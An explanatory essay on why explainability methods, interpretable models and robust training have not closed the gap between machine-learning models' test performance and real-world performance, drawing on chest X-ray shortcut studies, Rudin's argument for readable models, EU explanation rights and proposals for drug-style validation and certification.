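# Why explainability and robustness tools have not closed the gap between AI in testing and AI in use

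## What the gap is and what the tools are meant to do

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples instead of having programmers write them. Hospitals use machine learning models to flag abnormal X-rays, lenders use them to score applicants, and websites use them to find abusive comments. These models often make more mistakes in real use than in testing, and the extra mistakes can affect some groups of people more than others. The deployment gap is the difference between a model's performance in testing and its performance in real use.

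Researchers have built two kinds of tools to prevent a gap between how AI performs in testing and how it performs in use. Explainability methods try to show what a model relies on, so that people can spot a bad rule before it does harm. Robustness methods change how a model is trained, so that it still performs well when inputs or conditions change. The gap remains despite both, and specialists disagree about why. Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have published large collections, which lets anyone train a model on one collection and test it on another.

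### Why a test score promises little about another source

A developer starts with examples that each pair an input, such as an X-ray film, with a label, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". The developer sets some aside as a test set and trains the model on the rest, using an algorithm that adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Memorising the training films does not help the model on the test set, so its accuracy there is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further films of the same kind.

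A test score estimates how a model will perform only on new examples of the same kind as the test examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calculates that about 10,000 test examples are enough to put the measured error rate within one percentage point of the true one, with 95% confidence, and that halving the uncertainty takes four times as many. But the calculation assumes that the test examples are a random draw from the population the model will serve. If they are a random draw from one hospital's archive, a bigger test set makes the estimate more precise only for that hospital.

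The same book describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of that age, so it collected blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have scored as well on any test set drawn from the same samples. That score would not have shown whether the classifier could tell a sick sixty-year-old from a healthy one.

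Medical statisticians therefore distinguish two kinds of test. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as testing on the population that supplied the training data, and external validation as testing on people from another location, period or setting. Here, external validation means a test in a place that was not involved in building the model. Machine-learning researchers call a test in-distribution if its data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they do not.

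Models usually perform worse on data from outside the source they were developed on. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most models did, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The internal score is a poor predictor of how much a model's performance will change. Among the studies that *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* tabulates, one voice model fell from 0.98 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while a brain-scan model rose from 96.4% accuracy to 98.2%. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine heart-sound models with similar internal scores, roughly 0.82 to 0.90, differed sharply in performance on two outside datasets.

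### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model later receives. In the usual notation, x is the input, y is the outcome, and p(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given an input.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker and have less contrast, but what counts as a pedestrian is the same.

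Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while the distribution of features for each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, flu causes much the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer patients have it in July. A symptom checker trained on January data will therefore diagnose flu too often in July.

The mix of groups in the data can also change, which is called subpopulation shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that text collections often contain several dialects without their makers knowing it. A spelling checker trained on nine American texts for every British one can score well overall and still do poorly in London, where the proportions are reversed, even though neither dialect has changed.

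In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the link between input and outcome, p(y|x), changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of American names for soft drinks. An order for "a coke" means one brand in some regions and any fizzy drink in others, and a listener could not tell which from the order alone.

In practice, several kinds of shift occur together when a model moves from testing to use. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked X-ray collections from different hospitals for changes in the inputs, in disease rates and in how both varied by demographic group, and found statistically significant shifts in every distribution it examined. A model can also cause a shift. If a lender learns that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts to lend on that basis, other applicants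 will start wearing Oxfords to get loans.

Every robustness method depends on assumptions about which shifts will occur, because learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the new data relate to the old. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example. If the correct label for every cat picture changed to "dog" overnight and the pictures stayed the same, nothing in the pictures could reveal the change.

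### A scanner mark, worked through

The most troublesome shifts involve a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the term as used for correlations that break down on data from another source, though they may survive in a test set from the same source as the training data. A shortcut that survives testing can hide how poorly the model will perform in use.

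Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-ray films from one hospital, half from patients with pneumonia and half from healthy people. One scanner leaves a mark on its films, and the mark appears on 450 of the pneumonia films and 50 of the healthy ones, perhaps because that scanner is on the ward for the sickest patients. The training films have the same proportions. A classifier uses only the mark and labels a film "pneumonia" whenever the mark is present.

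| | Mark on the film | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 450 films, all right | 50 films, all wrong |
| Healthy | 50 films, all wrong | 450 films, all right |

The classifier gets 900 of 1,000 films right, or 90%, without using any of the lung in the image. It scores 0% on sick patients without the mark. At a hospital where the mark appears on half of all films regardless of illness, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. A test set of 100,000 films from the first hospital would not have exposed this reliance on the mark, because the classifier would still have scored 90%.

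Accuracy is a crude measure, and the measures researchers prefer capture different parts of this failure. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the model flags, here 450 of 500. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick, here also 450 of 500. The two are equal only because half the films come from sick patients. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had pneumonia, and the mark appeared on the same shares of sick and healthy patients' films as before, the classifier would flag 90 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy people. Sensitivity would still be 90%, but positive predictive value would be 50%.

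Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in the other direction in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a detector on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and tested it at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. With the threshold set at each site to catch 95% of cases, positive predictive value rose from 1.5% to 40.1% at Mount Sinai, even though the model was slightly worse there at telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without.

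AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that last ability. Most models output a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, not on the threshold. It is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The mark reader has an AUROC of 0.90 at the first hospital and 0.50 at the second.

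Because only ranks count, a system can have a good AUROC and still be useless. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often act on estimates of 10% or more. If every estimate were divided by 100, no woman would reach that threshold, but the AUROC would still be 0.91. A milder version occurs in practice. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) took a classifier from NIH to Stanford, where its average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. At the old threshold, though, its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it missed more than 99 in 100 edema patients even though it still ranked them well.

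Averages over patients can also hide failures, which worst-group accuracy is meant to reveal. It is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and for the mark reader it is 0%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the field's standard measure of robustness to a changed mix of groups, but also shows that raising it can lower precision. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, provides a real example of such a group. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which shows on the film. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.940 on films with a drain and 0.770 on films without. The patients without a drain include those still waiting for a diagnosis, who need the classifier most.

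A fairness gap is a difference in an error rate between two groups. Suppose 250 of the 500 pneumonia patients are men and 250 are women, and the mark is on 240 of the men's films and 210 of the women's. The classifier then misses 4% of sick men and 16% of sick women, a gap of 12 points, although it was not given the patients' sex. In their 2024 study of medical images, Yang and colleagues counted missed cases for each disease. For the label "no finding", they counted sick people whom the model labelled healthy. They chose these errors because either mistake can delay treatment. The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 points.

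Zech and colleagues found a real case much like the scanner mark. A model they trained on pooled films from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources, but 0.815 on films from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Neural networks could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the films from those two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

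The team then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model scored 0.739 on films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's films and 0.1% of NIH's showed pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on films from those hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's. This is unusually direct evidence that a shortcut can raise the test score while lowering performance elsewhere. It does not mean that performance elsewhere always drops. In two of the study's five natural comparisons, external performance was not significantly worse, but both used the Indiana films, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, so they could have missed a moderate drop.

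### Three things that people call bias

People use the word "bias" for unequal error rates, a skewed sample or a wrong target, and arguments about whether a tool "removes bias" often switch between these meanings. Unequal error rates are a result, and the fairness gap measures them. A skewed sample and a wrong target are possible causes that arise at different stages. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces representation bias to how developers define and sample the population, and measurement bias to how they choose what to record, such as using arrests to measure crime.

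A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the thing that matters. In the best-known case, an American health care algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care used past cost as a proxy for illness. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, and that correcting the proxy substantially raised the share of Black patients it selected for extra care.

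A wrong target is harder to detect than a skewed sample, because every measure described so far compares the model's predictions with the recorded labels. A model could predict cost perfectly for every group and still direct help to the wrong people. External validation would not reveal the problem either if the new hospital recorded the same proxy.

### The tools

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Such explanations are needed because networks are too large to read. The one that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters. A feature attribution scores each input feature by its share in the output, and a saliency map draws these scores as a heatmap over an image. The important property of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model really does. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How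 can we trust opaque systems?* that a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but beyond anyone's grasp, so a useful explanation has to simplify, and that there is usually no independent record of the model's real workings to check the simplification against.

Interpretable models avoid that problem by being simple enough for a person to read the rule, such as a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted factors. If the scanner-mark classifier were a points system with the line "mark present: add 5", any doctor could spot the problem in seconds. Guidelines for medical prediction have long recommended publishing a model's coefficients for this reason, and Zech and colleagues judged that level of transparency "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning". The factors must also mean something to the reader, who can interpret a weight on blood pressure but not a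 weight on one pixel out of 50,000.

Robust training changes the model rather than the reader's understanding of it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) formally contrasts it with ordinary training. R_G(h) is the average loss of a model h on group G, and π_G is that group's share of the data. Ordinary training tries to minimize the overall average loss, Σ π_G R_G(h), while group-robust training tries to minimize the largest R_G(h) across the groups.

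If each error counts as a loss of 1, a lung reader that is right on 80% of films in each of the four groups has a loss of 0.2, both on average and on its worst group. The mark reader has a lower average loss, 0.1, but a loss of 1 on its worst group. Ordinary training would therefore pick the mark reader. Group-robust training would pick the lung reader, but only if someone had recorded which films carry the mark. Gourabathina and colleagues stress that the groups that matter may be unknown before deployment; during the COVID-19 pandemic, these groups changed with each variant and with vaccination. Other versions of robust training don't need named groups and guard against a range of possible shifts, but they risk preparing for shifts that never happen.

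### What must hold for a tool to close the gap

A hospital that buys a classifier with an explanation tool attached is relying on a chain of five links. For the scanner mark they look like this:

1. The explanation is faithful. If the classifier runs on the mark, the heatmap has to light up the mark.
2. It reveals the fault. A bright spot on a metal token is easy to read, but in Zech and colleagues' films about 36 of 49 image regions, on average, were each enough to identify NIH as the source. A faithful map of a trace like that would glow nearly everywhere, lungs included.
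3. Someone notices and acts. Chapagai and colleagues describe the usual assumption, that a reader will see when the model "looks in the wrong place". The reader must also distrust the answer, and someone must have the authority to withdraw or repair the model. The opposite outcome is overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong.
4. The repair holds in the new place. Developers could mask the token and retrain, and the network might then pick up the scanner's contrast or the image compression.
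5. The model's target was the right one. At Mount Sinai the label "pneumonia" included films on which the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility, so even a flawless model would have learned to predict what radiologists mention.

Interpretable models are faithful by design but still depend on the other four links. Robust training needs no explanation, but its developers must already know or guess what to guard against. They then depend on the repair working in new settings and on the target being right. One broken link is enough to leave the gap open, so a tool can work well and still change nothing for patients. For illustration, if each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. The real figures vary by tool and setting.

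The rival accounts of the gap differ largely over which step fails. The later questions cover the steps one by one: whether explanations are faithful to the model, whether they help people catch faults, whether repairs still work in a new setting, and whether the tools could have addressed the failures of deployed systems.

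## The case for the tools: improve explanations, or build models that need none

Researchers who still believe in explainability disagree about how to achieve it. Some think explanation methods are unfinished and would help if people designed and tested them better. Others think that when the stakes are high, people should use models simple enough to understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact, because the simple models can usually perform as well.

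### Methods that came before their purpose

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before settling what an explanation is for or how to tell a good one from a bad one. They reject a comparison with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which also produced working methods long before anyone had a theory of them. Deep learning had a clear measure of progress, they answer, because anyone could check whether a new network made fewer errors. Explanation methods have no agreed measure, so when two of them give conflicting accounts of the same prediction, researchers cannot say which to believe.

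LIME, a popular feature attribution method, explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple weighted sum to those outputs. The weights are the explanation. The user has to choose how far the copies may differ from the original, and that choice can change the weights. No one has specified what the choice should control, so users have no principled way to make it.

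Even a correct explanation may not help. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heatmap that highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found, but gives no risk factor, diagnosis or next step. Most methods also do not specify who could act on what they reveal. A developer who spots a fault can retrain the model, but a doctor usually cannot.

To see how common these problems are, the team collected 617 explainability papers from recent editions of three leading machine-learning conferences and used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to those answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, but only 11% formally defined explainability and only 11% included a study with human users.

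These figures are rough. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. The questions covered what papers claimed, not whether the claims were sound. About half the papers were on models that are interpretable by design and a quarter were mainly about post hoc explanation, so the percentages do not describe post hoc methods alone. The sample also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

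The team also surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc methods in a recent project. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 (76.5%) found the methods at least moderately helpful. More had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research backed it (29.4%). Five had never checked their explanations but expected them to be correct because they matched what the respondents already believed. People who judge explanations that way will miss the surprising ones, which are the most useful for finding a fault.

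About 70% of the 34 respondents worked at universities and fewer than a fifth in industry, so we can learn little from the survey about hospitals or banks. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked the tools may also have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The 76.5% therefore measures satisfaction and does not show that the tools found faults.

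On this account, finishing the tools means giving each method a stated purpose, a claim that an experiment could refute, and a test with the people who will use it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) offers one version of this, a card that accompanies an explanation and states what it guarantees. One of its two example cards is for SHAP, another widely used attribution method, in medical diagnosis. The card shows how stable the scores are and whether they have any firm connection to the prediction, which is possible only if the model has no strong interactions, where the effect of one feature depends heavily on another. A hospital could learn from such a card, but not from the scores alone, that its explanations mean very little.

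Some of the missing work is ordinary software engineering. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone using LIME to debug a medical model. Each explanation takes so long that it disrupts the work, and the user then cannot trace which version of the model produced a bad result. The paper proposes a standard architecture that stores versions, logs and past results. The survey gives some support to this diagnosis, since 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing systems.

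### A race to read the internals

In April 2025, Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* added a deadline to the argument for better tools. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is concerned with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Developers set the conditions for training such a model but do not design its internal workings, so they cannot say precisely why it makes a particular choice. Amodei wants researchers to develop mechanistic interpretability, which identifies the concepts and steps inside the network, into something like an MRI scan that can find a wide range of faults before a model is released.

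He expected such a scan to be possible within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. That is why he considered the work urgent, and why Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His evidence of progress included a map of over 30 million concepts in one commercial model, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion. In a separate exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

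Amodei admits that a gap remains between this research and its practical value, and he thinks it is too early for laws to require such scans. He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt from their criticism work on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. But a scan that hospitals or regulators rely on has a practical goal, so it would need the same kind of testing as any other explanation.

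### Reasons that people can contest

Another defence of explanations is that they help people contest decisions, whether or not they make AI more accurate. A lender's model may be right about 99 applicants in 100, but the hundredth still needs a way to find the mistake and object to it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses an influential version of this defence by the philosopher Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanation on people's interest in speaking up for themselves in an informed way.

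European law already includes a right of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase means. The case, summarized in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet Austria did not give her meaningful information about how it had reached its assessment.

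The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet that duty. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The words "actually applied" suggest that an approximation based on different factors would not be acceptable, although the CJEU's summary of the judgment sets no technical test of faithfulness.

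Other EU laws add to this right. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision with serious effects on them (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) that the Consumer Credit Directive replaces Article 86 in credit scoring, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right.

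The main objection is that an explanation may not show whether the decision was wrong. The court's suggestion about different data corresponds to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Huang and Grote argue that such statements are poor at revealing errors in the data or the computation. If a lender's file lists a debt that the applicant has already repaid, the statement about income is still true, but the applicant learns nothing about the debt. The court's other requirement, that companies disclose which data they used, would probably help more here.

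*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) uses small constructed cases to show that even a perfectly accurate explanation can fail in this way. In one case, the model gives a positive decision to a person with a value of 0.55. The accurate explanation is that everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a positive decision. Under the correct rule, people below 0.5 should get a negative one. The explanation therefore exposes a fault in the model, but this person has no ground for complaint because the decision about them was right.

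Huang and Grote suggest letting people query the model a limited number of times with inputs they have changed. The applicant with the repaid debt could remove that debt and see whether the answer changes. Górski instead wants a justification in legal terms, and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a lender can comply on paper without helping the borrower. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing a second system's approximation of the model, and the model itself may have worked differently. Neither proposal fully solves this problem.

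### Rudin's argument for readable models

That problem disappears if the model is its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for this solution. It has four steps:

1. A post hoc explanation of an opaque model is always partly wrong or incomplete.
2. In high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment, these defects do serious harm.
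3. For most of these decisions, an interpretable model exists that is about as accurate as the best opaque one.
4. Organizations should therefore use the interpretable model, and anyone who wants to use an opaque one should have to show that it performs better.

Rudin argues that explanations must be partly wrong, because one that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race, so the journalists could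 not tell how it computed the scores from a model that only approximated them.

Her conclusion that people cannot trust an imperfect explanation is weaker, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still identify the one feature that matters, such as a scanner mark. Experiments would have to show how often real methods do this.

Rudin gives several reasons why opacity is especially harmful when the stakes are high. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to do that themselves, but many may not know this, and a readable model would let them see the omission. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation will struggle to find the error. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019)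 adds that machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks, such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake matters little.

### Why a simple model might be as accurate

The third step matters most to the argument, because many people assume that accuracy requires complexity. Rudin disputes this for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income). In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, her team compared algorithms on a fixed dataset and found that their performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organizers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. A fully interpretable model did just as well and won a prize.

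Her most striking example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

The three-rule model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of COMPAS. But COMPAS is one commercial product that experts designed by hand, so this result does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning in general.

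Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect simple, accurate models in many fields. The Rashomon set contains every model whose average loss is within a small margin, acceptable to the user, of the lowest loss that any model achieves on the data. Because data are finite and noisy, many different models often fit them almost equally well, so the set is large. A large and varied set probably includes some simple models. Rudin presents this as a theory that further cases could support or undermine, and it does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular task.

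A simple model can be hard to find even if it exists. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Problems of this type can take impossibly long to solve, though CORELS took under a minute on the Florida data. Many organizations also lack analysts with the right training. Rudin answers that in high-stakes work, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

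The Rashomon argument matters for the deployment gap because a developer cannot use test scores to choose among models that score about equally well, as the nine heart-sound models did. If some of the models are readable, an expert can at least reject those whose rules make no sense.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

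Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction that these patients were at low risk to decide whom to send home, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it had learned.

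In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to these data with an additive model, which gives each feature its own readable curve, adds a few terms for pairs of features, and sums the results. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with. The asthma pattern was visible in the model, as were similar patterns for chronic lung disease and heart disease. An expert could correct each one by hand without retraining the whole model.

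Testing would not have caught this fault. The link between asthma and survival was real in the records, so a model that used it scored better, and would have done so at any other hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. This makes the case unusually strong evidence for readable models. But finding the fault depended on asthma being a named column in the data, and on the people who read the rule knowing enough medicine to distrust it.

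### Images, language and wrong targets

Images are difficult for Rudin's argument because individual pixels mean nothing to a reader. Her answer is a type of network that compares parts of an image with parts of training photographs. To identify a bird, it compares the head, throat and feathers, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. These comparisons are the model's actual computation, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a reader can see which parts the model matched but not why it treats them as alike.

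Rudin also claims that an interpretable model, or even an explanation, would have revealed that Zech and colleagues' X-ray model was picking up the word "portable" on some films. That is plausible for a printed word, but much less so for the traces that let a network recognize a hospital from most regions of a film, because no single matched part would look suspicious.

Language is a bigger obstacle to replacing opaque models. In 2018 Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. In a 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still preferred interpretable models where feasible but accepted that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. Post hoc methods are often the only ones available for these systems. The case for replacing opaque models is therefore strongest for tabular data, as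 in credit scoring and criminal justice. In the 2026 survey, nine respondents used only interpretable models, and seven of them said the models had helped significantly and two moderately. This is weak evidence that people who use interpretable models are happy with them, and answers from nine volunteers cannot show how accurate the models were.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should ban opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A company can charge for each prediction of a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy, and she sees no way around this commercial obstacle except regulation.

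Neither proposal would correct a model with the wrong target. The CORELS list predicts arrests, and its rules cannot show how far arrests reflect crime rather than where the police patrol. Rudin argues that people can detect and debate bias more easily when they can read the model, and to some extent the same is true of a wrong target. Anyone who read the American health care algorithm's formula would have seen that it predicted cost, but would have needed separate data on how ill the patients were to see why that was a problem.

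## The case for looking elsewhere: local testing, broader data, or the task itself

People who want better explanations or readable models agree that someone should understand a model before relying on it for serious decisions, but many of their critics think this is the wrong requirement. Some would test whether a model works without trying to explain its reasoning. Others expect the deployment gap to shrink as developers train larger models on more varied data. Still others think developers often give models the wrong task, a problem that neither tests nor data can fix.

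### Testing a model like a drug

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases the evidence was that patients improved. Convincing theories have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Supporters of testing conclude that where causal knowledge is patchy, a good trial provides better evidence than a convincing explanation.

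Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply this reasoning to medical AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make AI decisions transparent or reduce bias, as many people hope, when the decisions are about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation instead. An explanation method can correctly describe how a model generally behaves and still be wrong about how it read a particular patient's X-ray.

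*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved used models that people cannot interpret, and it warns against requiring post hoc explanations for them. *To explain or not to explain?* reports a similar argument that clinicians may care less about how a source produced its information than about whether the source is accurate and validated.

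Supporters of testing also read the asthma case differently from supporters of readable models. They argue that the model correctly estimated the risk of dying under the care hospitals then gave, and that the mistake would have been to use that estimate to decide who could do without the care. The remedy they propose is a label, like a drug's list of approved uses, that names the exact task tested and discourages every other use. The criticism is fair, but the researchers knew about the pattern only because a readable rule showed it.

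A drug-style system would test a model in three stages. Developers would try it on data from many settings to find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. Hospitals would then compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time and measures their outcomes. After release, someone would keep auditing the model as patients and treatments changed.

### Certification instead of explanation

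In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, argue that certification should replace explanation altogether for the people who use AI systems. They compare an AI system to a prescription drug. Patients cannot judge the pharmacology, but they benefit from the drug because they trust a certified doctor and pharmacist. Similarly, users would rely on AI outputs that qualified experts had checked.

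Their plan has eight steps. Three concern design: experts would give feedback while a system runs, developers would adapt its interface to those experts, and both would work together on the training data. The other five concern checking:

- standard tests for each field
- panels of experts who set the criteria for passing
- certificates that record performance under controlled conditions
- audit trails that follow accuracy in different settings
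- networks of experts who can challenge a system's outputs

Developers could still study a model's internals to debug it. Afroogh and colleagues object only when someone presents the results to users as the reasons for a decision.

They also argue on logical grounds that explanation methods are beyond repair. Suppose a simpler model, M₂, is meant to explain an opaque model, M₁. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, M₁ was not opaque and M₂ is unnecessary. If M₂ falls short, the relation between the two models is unclear, so people need M₃ to explain it, then M₄, and so on endlessly.

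The first half of this argument is close to Rudin's, but the second half does not follow, because people can check a partial explanation against the model directly. If a heatmap highlights a scanner mark, a developer can cover the mark and see whether the model's answer changes, without needing a third model.

Afroogh and colleagues argue against having experts certify the explanations as well as the performance, because an expert's approval cannot make an unfaithful explanation faithful and would produce only "expert-endorsed misinformation".

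### The limits of a test

A test covers only the conditions in which it was run. The comparison with drugs is weakest here. A drug has the same chemical composition in every hospital, even though patients differ from the volunteers in its trials. But a classifier is used with new scanners, record-keeping habits and patients, and its developer may also update it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developer of a sepsis-prediction tool claimed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, while a later study of the tool in use measured 0.63.

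Adding more tests does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose one study shows that a classifier is accurate on stored X-rays from many hospitals, and another shows that doctors miss fewer cases of pneumonia when they get accurate advice from AI. Together, the studies do not establish that this classifier will help doctors, because the doctors in the second study may have used a different classifier, seen sicker patients or had more time for each film.

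Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts this as a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

When one inference follows another, the evidence for each may be strong enough for its intended use without being strong enough for the two combined. The second inference must also start from the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period that the first ends with, or someone must supply evidence that the differences do not matter. Reynolds gives an example from law. Companies advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because the tools retrieved real documents before answering, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

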